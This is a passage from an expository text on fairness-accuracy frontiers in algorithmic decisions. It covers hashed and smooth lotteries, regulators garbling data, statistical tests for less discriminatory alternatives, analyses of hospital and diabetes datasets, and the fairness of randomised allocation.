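Hashing does improve with finer covariates. Cotter and colleagues prove that if the types of people hashed separately are about equally common, the mismatch falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of types. They also propose variable binning for mixtures of models, which sorts people into clusters and divides each cluster into one slice per model, sized to match that model's probability in the mixture. Each model then decides for everyone in its slice.

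They tested these methods on mixtures of three to five linear models, trained on six datasets to make the true positive rates in a protected group close to those in the whole population at four false positive rates. On the law school data, thresholding changed the sum of the four true positive rates by 0.099 from the mixture's on test records, and the difference between the group and the population by up to 0.11. Hashing changed these by 0.001 and 0.03, and variable binning by less than 0.001 and 0.02. Thresholding did poorly on three of the six datasets but matched the mixture well on COMPAS.

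Hashing can give different decisions to people who are nearly alike. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, compared separate hashed thresholds with one random threshold for everyone, which amounts to a single draw. With separate thresholds, two people with almost the same covariates and acceptance probabilities close to one half get different decisions about half the time, which is nearly as bad as possible. With a common threshold, their decisions differ only if the threshold falls between their two probabilities, and the chance of this is the difference between those probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that no other method preserves similar treatment better. However, a common threshold makes the overall rates vary more, as in the table above.

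Their compromise uses a hash function that is more likely to give similar people the same number. For two people at distance d, it raises the permitted difference in treatment by at most d/2 plus a small constant, and the overall rates still come close to those of the original rule with high probability. Cotter and colleagues get a similar effect by hashing clusters of similar people instead of individuals. The more people share a random number, the further the realised rates can stray from the expected ones. Both methods require someone to decide which people count as similar, and Cotter and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity.

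### Lotteries whose odds change smoothly

Hashing does not change the acceptance probabilities, but these can jump. Many research funders use partial lotteries, which fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among those in between. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using them in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, and the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation now use them too. A proposal's chance of funding can change abruptly when a reviewer's score moves it from one tier to another.

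*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 1/2 chance of the remaining award. Raising one review of the next-best proposal by one point brings it into the lottery. Its chance jumps from 0 to 1/3, and the chances of the other two fall to 1/3.

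Their 2025 paper proves that instability can be far worse than this. Under the Swiss procedure, and under the simpler method of drawing lots among all proposals above a threshold, a tiny change in the estimate for one proposal can turn a selection with no randomness into an equal lottery among all applicants. They designed a replacement, MERIT, that starts from a range of plausible scores for each proposal. It chooses the selection probabilities that maximise the expected number of truly top proposals selected, under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. MERIT never makes that extreme jump, but it can still be unstable. The 2026 paper simulated the award of oral presentations at two machine learning conferences, using real reviews of several thousand accepted papers. Under both MERIT and the Swiss procedure, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of an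 oral presentation by more than 0.3.

The 2026 paper proposes a Clipped Linear Lottery, in which an applicant with average score u has the selection probability

p = w × u + b, cut off at 0 and 1

The slope w sets how quickly the probability rises with the score, and the organiser chooses b so that the probabilities add up to the number of places. Suppose four applicants with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two places, and w is 2. Then b is −0.6 and the probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7 and the probabilities become 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so the second and third applicants still compete for one place, with slightly different chances.

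The paper calls a lottery L-smooth if the total change in all applicants' probabilities is at most L times the total change in the review scores. Setting w = L / (2D) guarantees this, where D is the most that one unit of change in a single review can change the scores. If the score is the average of r reviews, D is 1/r. The factor of 2 is there because a change in one applicant's score also shifts b, which affects everyone else.

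A smoother lottery gives more places to weaker applicants. With n applicants, k places and r reviews each, the expected total score that the lottery loses compared with taking the top k is at most

k × (1 − k/n) / (2 × L × r)

With 100 applicants, 10 places, five reviews scored from 0 to 1 and L = 1, Goldberg and colleagues' method has a loss of at most 0.9, whereas an equal lottery among all applicants can lose 9. Changing one review by 0.1 then changes any applicant's chance by at most 0.05. They also prove that no L-smooth lottery can guarantee a loss below 0.81 in this case, so their method is close to the best possible. On the real review data, it lost less at every level of smoothness than softmax sampling, a standard alternative that gives every applicant some chance.

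These guarantees concern one applicant's odds before the draw and assume that a point on the review scale is a meaningful unit. They don't limit the gap between groups. The two rules that equalise errors in the screening test have this clipped linear form, with low, middle and high results scored 0, 1 and 2. But when the clinic in case 1 had places for only half of its patients, equalising the errors required probabilities of 1/6, 1 and 7/12 for these results. The probabilities rise and then fall, so they can't come from a lottery in which a higher score never lowers a person's chance.

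### Noise in the inputs

Randomness can also be added to the data before the rule is applied. If the clinic always enrols people with middle and high results, and a laboratory relabels a random 3/8 of low results as "middle", the expected errors are again (0.32, 0.32). *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of settings in which people respond strategically to a rule, describes a result in which noisier signals of people's features improve both accuracy and fairness between groups. The same line of work finds that the most accurate rule in such settings may have to be randomised, and the survey notes that randomised rules can be legally problematic.

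Noise in the inputs is most useful to someone who controls the data but not the rule. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who cares about the gap between two groups' errors. An agent, such as a hospital or a bank, chooses the rule and cares only about a weighted sum of those errors. The regulator can replace the covariates with a garbling, a coarser or noisier version of them. The agent knows how the garbling works but sees only its output. In 1997, for example, administrators at UC Berkeley grouped applicants' law school test scores into intervals before passing them to the law school's admissions committee. Other garblings delete a covariate, as when laws stop employers from asking about criminal records, or add random noise, as the US Census Bureau does to protect privacy.

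The agent's response determines whether a garbling works. Suppose the groups in case 1 are equally large and the clinic wants the fewest mistakes. Given the true results, it uses rule 011, and the errors are (0.20, 0.26). The regulator wants errors of (0.32, 0.32) and has the laboratory relabel a random 3/8 of low results as "middle". Only 40% of the people with that label need a place, so the clinic turns all of them away. This amounts to rule 001, with errors of (0.16, 0.34), and the gap triples from 0.06 to 0.18. If the laboratory relabels the same results as "high" instead, 67% of the people with that label need a place, the clinic enrols them all, and the errors are (0.32, 0.32).

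#### What the regulator can achieve

Lemma 1 of Liang and colleagues shows that a regulator can bring about an achievable error pair in this way exactly when the agent likes the pair at least as much as its best choice without information. In case 1, a clinic with no information could enrol nobody, for an average error of 0.53, or everybody, for 0.47. The regulator can therefore bring about only the achievable pairs with an average error of at most 0.47, and can bring about all of them.

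The clinic can always ignore the data, so no pair outside this set is possible. To reach a pair inside it, the regulator reduces each patient's data to a recommendation, "enrol" or "do not enrol", drawn with the probabilities of the desired rule. If the clinic disobeyed only the "enrol" recommendations, it would turn everybody away, and if it disobeyed only the "do not enrol" recommendations, it would enrol everybody. The clinic therefore follows both recommendations as long as the desired pair is at least as good for it as either blanket decision.

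Proposition 5 applies this to the whole fairness-accuracy frontier. With balanced covariates, the regulator can reach all of it if and only if the agent likes both group-optimal points at least as much as having no information. With skewed covariates, the same condition applies instead to the favoured group's optimal point and the fairness-optimal point. Checking the two ends is enough because every other frontier point lies on or directly below the straight line between them, so the agent likes it at least as much as some point on that line. In case 1 the two ends have average errors of 0.25 and 0.32, so the regulator can reach the whole frontier.

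The regulator can also be almost powerless. Suppose a missed case in case 1 counts five times as much as an unnecessary place. Even among people with a low result, 20% need a place, so enrolling them gives a lower average loss than turning them away. The clinic would therefore enrol everybody with or without the test, for average losses of 0.52 for red people and 0.42 for blue people. Turning away 21% of people with low results would give both groups a loss of 0.487, but it would raise the overall average loss, and no garbling can make the clinic do it. Liang and colleagues find that the regulator can reach the entire frontier in one of their two medical datasets, but that some regulators cannot reach the point they want in the other.

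These results assume that the regulator knows how the agent weighs the two groups, and that the agent has no other source of data. A clinic that can run its own test can get around the garbling. The regulator may also have to use odd garblings, and Liang and colleagues leave open what it could achieve if the garbling could not be random or had to respect the order of the test results.

### Blurring an input or banning it

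A ban is a garbling that removes an input, so the best garbling is never worse than a ban. A ban can still be the best garbling, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. Half of each group is of type 1. A test is always right about red people but right about only 60% of blue people, and there are no other covariates. If the regulator bans the test, the agent can only guess, and the error rates for red and blue people are (0.5, 0.5). If the agent sees the test, they are (0, 0.4). Adding noise to the test gives error pairs on the straight line between these two points, where only (0.5, 0.5) has no gap. A ban is therefore best for a regulator who wants the smallest gap, although it makes both groups worse off.

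This changes if the regulator can use group identity when adding the noise. It can pass on the test results of blue people unchanged and reverse the results of a random 40% of red people. The errors are then (0.4, 0.4), which are equal across groups and lower than (0.5, 0.5), so the regulator no longer has any reason to ban the test.

Liang and colleagues call the general version a shaded garbling. The regulator sends the agent the best recommendation for each member of the worse-off group. Members of the better-off group get theirs with probability

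β = (e_wrong − e_other) / (e_wrong − e_best)

and the opposite recommendation otherwise. Here e_best is the better-off group's lowest possible error, e_wrong is its error if every decision is reversed, and e_other is the lowest possible error of the worse-off group. In case 1 the values are 0.16, 0.84 and 0.26, so β is 0.853. About 147 of every 1,000 red people get the wrong recommendation, and both groups have an error of 0.26.

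If a regulator puts fixed weights on the errors and the gap, and the agent prefers equal errors to having no information, the shaded garbling is optimal when the gap has more weight than the better-off group's error. When the gap has less weight, the regulator should reveal everything. The levelling-down objection applies here too.

The agent sees only the recommendation, so it never needs to learn anyone's group. Its rule is formally blind to group, but the procedure as a whole treats red and blue people with the same test result differently. Liang and colleagues ask how the legal idea of disparate treatment should apply to such a procedure.

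Two of their results give conditions under which a ban is worse than noise for every regulator who accepts FA dominance. Both assume that the agent prefers the group-optimal points under the existing covariates to having no information.

- Proposition 6 concerns a ban on group identity, which is worse for all these regulators exactly when the other covariates are strictly balanced, as explained earlier. In case 2, a regulator who can use group identity equalises the errors at 0.16 instead of 0.18 by giving 7.5% of blue people the wrong recommendation.
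- Proposition 8 concerns a ban on any other covariate when the regulator may use group identity. The ban is worse for all of them if the covariate is decision-relevant, meaning that in each group there are people for whom one value of it makes decision 1 strictly better and another value makes decision 0 strictly better.

In the abstract of the published article, Liang and colleagues state both conclusions for inputs that are not skewed.

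In university admissions, test scores help to predict college success in every group. If a university may also consider group identity, every regulator does better by using the scores in some form than by excluding them. If the university may not consider group identity, a regulator who cares enough about the gap in errors between groups may prefer to drop the scores. Liang and colleagues suggest that a nationwide ban on affirmative action could give some universities a reason to stop using test scores.

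The comparison with noise matters because a regulator may not be able to add noise so precisely. If the regulator can only reveal a covariate in full or ban it, the ban can be better even where Proposition 8 applies. In the example with the perfect test for red people, a regulator who wants equal errors prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.4) whether or not the agent knows people's groups.

### Data that allow only fair rules

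Shading works because the agent wants accuracy. A regulator who does not trust the agent at all can release data from which nobody can build an unfair rule. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* describes a government body that releases such data to a recruitment agency. Agarwal and Deshpande construct randomised versions of the data for equal acceptance rates, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The best rule built on the randomised data is as accurate as the best fair rule built on the original data.

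Their earlier example with 800 people shows how this can work for equal acceptance rates. The regulator replaces the covariate values with the label "strong" or "weak". In group A, where everyone has x1, it assigns each label to half the people by lottery. In group D, where only half have x1, it labels those people "strong" and the rest "weak". Half of each group has each label, so every rule that uses only the label accepts the two groups at equal rates. The most accurate such rule accepts the people labelled "strong", and it matches the best randomised rule for this example.

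The regulator has to draw each label once and keep it. If the agency could request fresh labels for the same people, it would soon recognise the members of group A, because only their labels would change.

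## Testing a rule against the frontier

Every frontier so far was calculated from need rates that the clinic knew exactly. But a hospital, regulator or court usually has only a rule already in use and a sample of past cases. From these it has to judge whether another rule using the same covariates would have lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap between the two groups' errors.

### The less discriminatory alternative

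In the United States, whether a rule is on the frontier can decide a lawsuit. Under a 1991 statute, an employer may not use a selection procedure that disproportionately harms one group unless the procedure is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if another practice, known as a less discriminatory alternative, would meet the employer's legitimate needs with less harm to the group. In Liu and Molinari's formulation, a challenger has to show that the group errors of the employer's rule are not on the fairness-accuracy frontier.

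The translation is not exact. In case 2 of the screening test, rule 001 has errors of 0.16 for red people and 0.26 for blue people. It is on the frontier because every other choice raises the red error. But tossing a coin for people with a middle result gives both groups an error of 0.18. If the groups are equally large, mistakes fall from 210 to 180 per 1,000 people. A challenger could reasonably call the coin a less discriminatory alternative, since the clinic's legitimate interest is presumably in making few mistakes overall. FA dominance also requires that neither group's error rises, a condition the statute does not obviously impose.

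The frontier includes lotteries between rules. In the earlier example, the three rules had errors of (0.10, 0.30), (0.22, 0.22) and (0.30, 0.10). A firm that uses the middle rule is off the frontier only because a coin toss between the other two gives (0.20, 0.20). A court that did not accept a lottery as an alternative practice would compare the firm's rule only with the other two, and neither has lower errors for both groups.

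### Estimating the set one direction at a time

To estimate the frontier, Liu and Molinari first estimate the achievable set through its support function. This function takes a direction q, which is a pair of numbers (q_r, q_b) whose squares add up to 1, and returns the largest value of q_r × e_r + q_b × e_b that any rule can produce. Both numbers are negative when the direction points down and to the left, towards lower errors. The cells contribute separately, so

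h(q) = q · e(enrol nobody) + sum over all cells x of max(0, q · Δ(x))

where the dot means multiplying the red parts together, multiplying the blue parts together, and adding the results. A cell counts only if enrolling it moves the errors in the chosen direction.

In case 1, let q = (−0.6, −0.8). Enrolling nobody has errors of (0.48, 0.58), whose dot product with q is −0.752. Enrolling the low cell, with effects of (0.32, 0.16), would change this by −0.32, so the clinic leaves it out. Enrolling the middle cell adds 0.04 and the high cell 0.384. The total is −0.328, so no rule can bring 0.6 × e_r + 0.8 × e_b below 0.328. Rule 011 reaches this minimum, with errors of 0.20 and 0.26.

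The same number is an average over patients, so a sample can estimate it. Suppose the records cover 1,000 red and 1,000 blue people. Score each patient 0 if rule 011 makes the right decision about them, −1.2 if it makes a mistake and they are red, and −1.6 if it makes a mistake and they are blue. (These are −0.6 and −0.8 divided by each group's share of the sample, one half.) With 200 mistakes about red people and 260 about blue people, the average score is

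−(200 × 1.2 + 260 × 1.6) / 2,000 = −0.328

The counts of 200 and 260 mistakes would vary from sample to sample. The standard error of the average is about 0.013, so the clinic knows fairly well how far the set reaches in this direction. Repeating the calculation for many directions gives the whole outline. Liu and Molinari prove that in large samples the estimation errors in all directions are jointly normal, which makes it possible to test statements about the frontier as a whole.

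With only three cells, the best decision in each is easy to see. With many covariates, a learning algorithm has to predict the losses first, and its mistakes can affect the estimate. Suppose it predicts a need rate of 0.6 instead of 0.7 for blue people with a middle result. Averaging the predicted losses would overstate the blue error by 0.02. But the best decision for the cell is still to enrol, so the average of the recorded mistakes is unaffected. The formula that Liu and colleagues use relies on the predictions only to choose the best decision, and takes the losses from recorded outcomes. A wrong prediction therefore affects the estimate only where it changes a decision. This mostly happens in cells where the decisions have nearly equal losses, so the effect is small. The Liu and Molinari draft of 2024 averaged predicted losses, and their 2025 revision replaced this with a debiased estimator.

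The 2024 theory requires a single best point in each direction, which coarse data may not give. The hexagon has straight edges, and every point on an edge is equally far out in the direction at right angles to it. Liu and Molinari therefore suggest jittering, or adding a little smooth random noise to each discrete covariate. This rounds the corners and can leave the estimated set as close to the true one as the analyst likes.

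#### From the outline to a test

Testing a rule means comparing the set of achievable pairs of group errors with the set of pairs that would improve on the rule, where neither error is higher and the gap is no larger. Both sets are convex. If the rule is on the frontier, the sets touch without overlapping, and a straight line can separate them. If it is not, they overlap and no such line exists. Liu and Molinari base their tests on this result, the separating hyperplane theorem.

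Suppose the clinic in case 1 enrols everyone with a middle or high result and 18.75% of those with a low result, so that the errors are (0.26, 0.29). The value of 2e_b − e_r is at least 0.32 for every rule and at most 0.32 for every pair in the improvement set. The line 2e_b − e_r = 0.32 therefore separates the achievable pairs from the improvement set, so the rule is on the frontier.

Suppose the clinic makes the error described at the beginning and copies need rates into the rule. If the groups are equally large, the overall need rates are 20%, 55% and 85% for low, middle and high results, and the clinic uses these as enrolment probabilities. The errors are (0.294, 0.364), a gap of 0.07. The rule's value of 2e_b − e_r is 0.434, and the sets overlap between 0.32 and 0.434. Scaled to a direction of length one, this overlap is 0.051, the smallest in any direction. The clinic would estimate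 this overlap from its sample and check whether the estimate is larger than chance could produce.

Liu and Molinari also estimate how far a rule is from the fairness-optimal point. For rule 011 in case 1, this is the distance from (0.20, 0.26) to (0.32, 0.32), or about 0.13. The distance does not show whether moving to the fairness-optimal point would be wise.

### Looking for a better rule

A more direct approach is to search a sample for a better rule, but such a search nearly always seems to find one, even when none exists. Suppose 200 patients fall into 100 cells of two, and half of all patients need the programme, but the covariates carry no information about which half. Every rule is then wrong half the time in the population. In the sample, the clinic can choose the decision that suits most patients in each cell. In about half of the cells, both patients have the same need and this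 rule makes no mistakes, while in the rest it makes one. The rule therefore appears to be wrong only about 25% of the time, which makes any rule in use look improvable.

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, avoid this by searching and testing on different records:

1. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part.
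2. On the training part, look for a candidate rule that improves on the rule in use.
3. On the test part, compare the two rules and compute a p-value, the probability of an advantage this large if the candidate were no improvement.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median of the p-values.
5. Conclude that the rule in use can be improved if the median is below half the significance level, for example below 0.025 for a test at the 5% level.

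Repeating the split keeps the result from depending on one lucky division of the records, and halving the threshold to 0.025 keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 5%. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have one. The median can be that low only if at least half of the splits have such a p-value. This can happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would be above 2.5%.

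The choice of candidate affects what the test can detect. Return to the clinic that copies need rates, and suppose the test part has 1,000 people from each group:

| Rule | Red error | Blue error | Gap | Reduction in gap | Standard error of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 0.294 | 0.364 | 0.070 | | |
| Middle and high | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Middle, high and 1/8 of low | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

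Both candidates improve on the rule in use in all three respects. The first has much lower errors, but its reduction in the gap could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for an improvement is only as strong as the weakest of the three comparisons. The second is less accurate than the first, but its reduction in the gap is three standard errors from zero. A clinic that chooses the most accurate rule it can find for the test part may therefore miss a real improvement.

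The approach works for any class of rules, because steps 3 to 5 do not depend on how step 2 found its candidate. It also produces a specific rule that the challenger can show to a court. But a failure to find an improvement proves little, since the search may have been poor or the sample small. An employer should not be able to cite such a failure as proof that its rule is on the frontier.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. The hospital ranked patients by a risk score and automatically enrolled the top 3% in an intensive care programme. Auerbach and colleagues found that the hospital could reduce the disparity between Black and White patients without losing accuracy. A plausible reason is that the score predicted the cost of a patient's care, and a rule that predicts illness directly can both reduce the disparity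 and improve accuracy.

### Two medical datasets

Liang and colleagues used the same hospital's data to find the shape of the frontier itself. They also analysed Strack and colleagues' dataset on the readmission of diabetes patients. The numbers here are from Liang and colleagues' 2024 draft.

The hospital data cover 48,784 patients and 149 covariates: 8 demographic variables, 34 indicators of chronic illness, 13 measures of cost, and 94 biomarkers and medications. A patient is of type 1 if they had more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year, which puts them above the 97th percentile. The diabetes data have 101,766 records and 25 covariates, and the groups are women and men. Here a patient is of type 1 if the hospital readmitted them. Both tests use 0-1 loss, and the rule is not allowed to use group identity.

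To estimate the group-optimal points, Liang and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts. They trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) on one group's records from four of the parts, then measured its errors for both groups on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with each part held out in turn, and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Rule trained for | Error of first group | Error of second group |
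|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (Black, White) | Black patients | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| | White patients | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Diabetes (women, men) | Women | 0.393 | 0.394 |
| | Men | 0.393 | 0.393 |

In the hospital data, White patients have less than half the error of Black patients even under the rule trained for Black patients, so the covariates appear to be skewed towards White patients. In the diabetes data, all four errors are almost equal, so both group-optimal points lie close to the line of equal errors, which is a special case of balance.

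#### The tests

Liang and colleagues tested both conclusions with the sample-splitting procedure, using five splits with two thirds of the records for training and 10,000 bootstrap samples for each p-value. (A bootstrap redraws the test records at random, with replacement, to see how much the result varies.)

The hospital data require only one test. The null hypothesis is that, under the rule best for Black patients, the White error is at least as high as the Black error. If the White error is lower than the Black error under that rule, it must also be lower under the rule best for White patients, since switching to that rule can only lower the White error and raise the Black one. The median p-value was below 0.0001 for both random forests and linear rules.

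Liang and colleagues tested a different hypothesis on the diabetes data, because errors that are almost equal could fall on either side of the equal-error line by chance. Their null hypothesis was that the errors of women and men differ by 0.01 or more at one or both of the group-optimal points. The median p-value was below 0.0001 for linear rules and 0.0437 for random forests, the latter low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level but not at 5%.

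The p-value for linear rules is surprisingly low. A third of the records is about 34,000 people, with at most 17,000 in the smaller group. With errors near 0.4, the difference between the groups then has a standard error of at least 0.005. Even if the estimated difference were zero, a margin of 0.01 would be only about two standard errors away, which gives a p-value near 0.03. Only the result for random forests fits this calculation, so the evidence for balance is probably closer to that weaker result.

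#### The shapes of the frontiers

Liang and colleagues estimated the frontiers for linear rules, using the convex-hull method described earlier. Finding the linear rule with the fewest weighted mistakes is computationally hard, so they replaced the count of mistakes with a smoother penalty, the hinge loss, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Because this search can miss the best rules, the true frontier may be somewhat better for both groups than the estimated one.

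In the hospital data, the two group-optimal points are close together, and along almost all of the frontier, both errors increase as the gap between them shrinks. Liang and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the errors at the two points differ by 0.01 or more, with a p-value below 0.0001. That margin is large relative to the error for White patients, which is 0.018. The frontier's shape is consistent with the same rule being best for both groups but the covariates predicting the outcome better for White patients. Too few patients share the same covariates to test this directly.

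Much of the gap arises because high need is rare. A rule that enrols nobody has an error of about 0.06 for Black patients and 0.02 for White patients, because high need is about three times as common among Black patients. The rule best for Black patients lowers their error by almost a third and hardly changes the error for White patients. To equalise the errors, the designer mostly has to make more mistakes about White patients, and the fairness-optimal point has such high errors that a designer who only counts mistakes would prefer to enrol nobody. No garbling of the data could therefore lead a hospital with that aim to choose the fairness-optimal point. This result might be quite different under a loss that counted a missed case more heavily.

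The finding of Auerbach and colleagues is consistent with this. The hospital's rule was off the frontier, so it could become fairer without raising either group's error. Once it reached the frontier, nearly every further gain in equality would raise both groups' errors.

In the diabetes data, the frontier is almost a single point, much as in the earlier case where the two groups have the same distribution of covariates and types. The covariates also predict little. About 46% of patients were readmitted, so predicting no readmission for anyone is wrong 46% of the time, while the best forest is wrong 39% of the time. A hospital that wants to minimise total mistakes would do better at any group-optimal or fairness-optimal point than with no data, so a regulator who controls the data could achieve any point on the frontier.

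Liang and colleagues also estimated how much a designer gains from using a separate linear rule for each group. In both datasets, designers who minimise total mistakes gained almost nothing, because the group-optimal points hardly moved. Designers who look only at the gap between groups gained nothing, because they can close it with or without separate rules. A designer who closes the gap but breaks ties by accuracy could still gain, and designers who gave weight to both accuracy and the gap benefited most. These results are relevant to a dispute in medicine, where supporters of race-aware algorithms tend to argue from total accuracy and supporters of race-blind ones from the gap between groups.

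Liang and colleagues still report the link between skew and levelling down in the abstract of their published 2026 article, and that link is the reason for these tests. On the 2024 figures, a designer who cares enough about equality could defend higher errors for both groups in the hospital data but not in the diabetes data.

### What a finite sample costs each group

A designer who aims for a point on the frontier also has to learn the rule from a sample, and so will miss the point by some distance. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how the resulting loss falls on the two groups. In their model, the designer predicts a numerical outcome with one linear formula for everyone. They note that lenders in the United States face this constraint, because people commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate models for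 different groups. The designer minimises λ times the red group's expected squared error plus (1 − λ) times the blue group's. In their setting the frontier is usually balanced, so varying λ from 0 to 1 traces all of it.

A version with one covariate shows the main effect. Suppose the covariate has a variance of 1 in each group and λ is one half. The outcome rises by 1 per unit of the covariate among red people and by 3 among blue people, so the best common slope is 2. Each group's error is then 1 more than it would be with the group's own slope, because (2 − 1)² and (3 − 2)² are both 1. If the sample gives a slope of 2.1 instead, the red group's excess error rises by 0.21 to 1.21 and the blue group's falls by 0.19 to 0.81, but the designer's average rises by only 0.01.

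This happens because the average is flat at its minimum but each group's error is not. A small mistake in the slope hardly changes the designer's objective, but it shifts error from one group to the other almost one for one. The designer gets a different division of errors from the one λ was meant to produce, and would not detect this by checking the overall loss.

The best way to estimate the formula depends on what the designer already knows. A lender may have the characteristics of every applicant but repayment records for only a few. It can then treat the covariances, which describe how the covariates vary together, as known. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in that case, no method has a smaller worst-case loss than estimating a separate formula for each group by least squares and combining the two with the weights that would be right for the whole population. In the example, these weights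 are λ and 1 − λ, each multiplied by the variance of the covariate in the corresponding group.

If the covariances are unknown, the designer should run one weighted least-squares regression on all the records, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. But not knowing the covariances adds a second source of error. For example, if the designer knows the slopes of 1 and 3 exactly, but the covariate happens to have a variance of 1.2 among the sampled red people, the common slope is (1.2 × 1 + 3) / 2.2 = 1.91 instead of 2. Red people's excess error falls to 0.83 and blue people's rises to 1.19. The effect is proportional to the difference between the slopes, so it disappears when the slopes are equal.

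Whether the covariances are known also determines how to divide a budget for data collection. When they are known, most of the loss comes from uncertainty about the groups' slopes. With one covariate, the designer should then collect records from each group in proportion to the product of its weight in the objective, the standard deviation of its covariate and the standard deviation of its noise. If red people have a weight of 0.8 and everything else is equal, 800 of 1,000 records should come from them. When the covariances are unknown and the groups are very different, most of the loss comes from error in estimating the covariances, and the designer should move towards equal samples even though the objective gives red people more weight.

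Fallah and colleagues also bound the error for all values of λ at once, which matters if the designer estimates the whole frontier before choosing a point on it. The distance between the achieved and intended errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. They find the same mechanisms in logistic regression, including a term that moves error between the groups and cancels out in the designer's objective.

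Any rule learned from data lies slightly off the true frontier, so with enough records a test will reject almost every rule in use. The size of the possible improvement then matters more than the p-value. The candidate rule from the sample-splitting test is a more realistic benchmark than the true frontier because it was learned from a limited set of records, as the employer's rule had to be.

### When some outcomes are missing

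All of these methods assume that the records show each person's type. With selective labels, some people's types are missing, and the remaining records can be misleading. In case 1 under rule 001, the recorded errors are 10% for red people and 20% for blue people, but the true errors are 16% and 34%, because the clinic sees outcomes only for high results.

If the clinic admitted some people from every cell by lottery, it can correct for the missing outcomes by weighting the recorded ones, as in the earlier discussion of exploration. Liu and colleagues combine this weighting with the support function to estimate the frontier and its margin of error, and to test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Their method requires that everyone had a chance of selection that was not too close to zero, a condition that fails when a deterministic rule turned away a whole cell. It also requires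 that selection was unrelated to need among people with the same covariates, which fails if doctors acted on information missing from the records.

Without these conditions the frontier is uncertain, but some rules are still provably bad. Suppose the clinic in case 1 enrols people with low and high results and turns away everyone with a middle result. It knows nothing about needs in the middle cell, but it knows that only 10% of the red people and 30% of the blue people with a low result needed their place. If it stops enrolling people with a low result, the red error falls by 0.32 and the blue error by 0.16. Decisions in the middle cell stay the same, so the improvement doesn't depend on the missing outcomes.

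A strict rule can prevent a clinic from collecting evidence against it. The records of a clinic that uses rule 001 cannot rule out that nobody with a low or middle result needs the programme, in which case the rule would be the best possible. A challenger who has only those records therefore cannot show that the rule is off the frontier, even though in case 2 it makes 16 more mistakes per 100 blue people than rule 011.

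Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test for deterministic rules, with accuracy measured by 0-1 loss and fairness by equality of acceptance rates. The test rejects a rule only if no possible set of missing outcomes would put it on the frontier. The analyst must compute the rule's errors and the frontier from the same set of outcomes, because combining the best case for one with the worst case for the other would describe a population that cannot exist. For a rejected rule, they construct a single alternative that lowers both groups' errors, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap in acceptance rates. Their October 2026 draft contains no empirical application; software and applications are in preparation.

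### Separate measures of accuracy and fairness

Using acceptance rates brings the test closer to the law, since complaints about hiring usually concern the share of each group that gets the job. It also changes how some rules are judged. In the earlier version of the screening test, both groups have the same need rates but different shares of each result. Rule 001 is best for both groups there, with errors of 0.13 for red people and 0.22 for blue people, but it accepts 45% of red people and 30% of blue people.

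If the clinic also enrols half of the people with a middle result, it accepts 50% of each group. The errors rise to 0.14 for red people and 0.26 for blue people, which is one extra mistake per 100 red people and four per 100 blue people. The gap between the errors grows from 0.09 to 0.12. A designer who judges fairness by errors would reject the change, even though it closes the whole gap in acceptance rates.

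In the support function, this adds a third number to each cell: the change in the difference between the groups' acceptance rates when the clinic enrols everyone in that cell. It is +0.15 for the low and high cells and −0.30 for the middle one. The formula is otherwise the same, and a third entry in q gives the weight on this difference. Liu and colleagues use this formula to test whether the fairness-accuracy frontier coincides with the Pareto frontier. The two differ in this example because the Pareto frontier consists of rule 001 alone. A clinic in this position could not justify or reject a rule by its errors alone, and would first have to settle which measure of fairness the law or its own policy requires.

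## Whether randomising is fair to the people affected

The frontier describes each group's average error, but a lottery decides what happens to individual people, and they may object to it even when the averages improve. The strength of their objection depends on why the clinic draws lots. Three lotteries from the screening test show the range:

- **Scarce places.** The clinic in case 1 has places for only half of its patients. It enrols everyone with a high result and draws lots for the remaining places among people with a middle result.
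- **Balancing.** The clinic in case 2 has enough places for everyone. It tosses a coin for people with a middle result, because most of the blue ones need the programme and most of the red ones do not.
- **Gap-closing.** The clinic in case 1 has enough places for everyone. It enrols a random 3/8 of the people with a low result, most of whom do not need the programme, to make the two groups' errors equal.

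The table compares each lottery with the most accurate deterministic rule available to the same clinic, counting mistakes about 1,000 red and 1,000 blue people.

| Lottery | Mistakes without it | Mistakes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce places | 500 | 480 |
| Balancing | 300 | 360 |
| Gap-closing | 460 | 640 |

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Suppose two patients have the same need and one place is left. Giving it to either does the same amount of good, so a planner who maximises expected benefit has no reason to prefer a coin toss to simply choosing one of them. John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from three axioms, one of which requires social choices to follow expected utility theory. The philosopher Christian Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that this axiom implies a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond thought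 this conflicted with what people feel about justice, and objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that the coin toss is better because it is fair.

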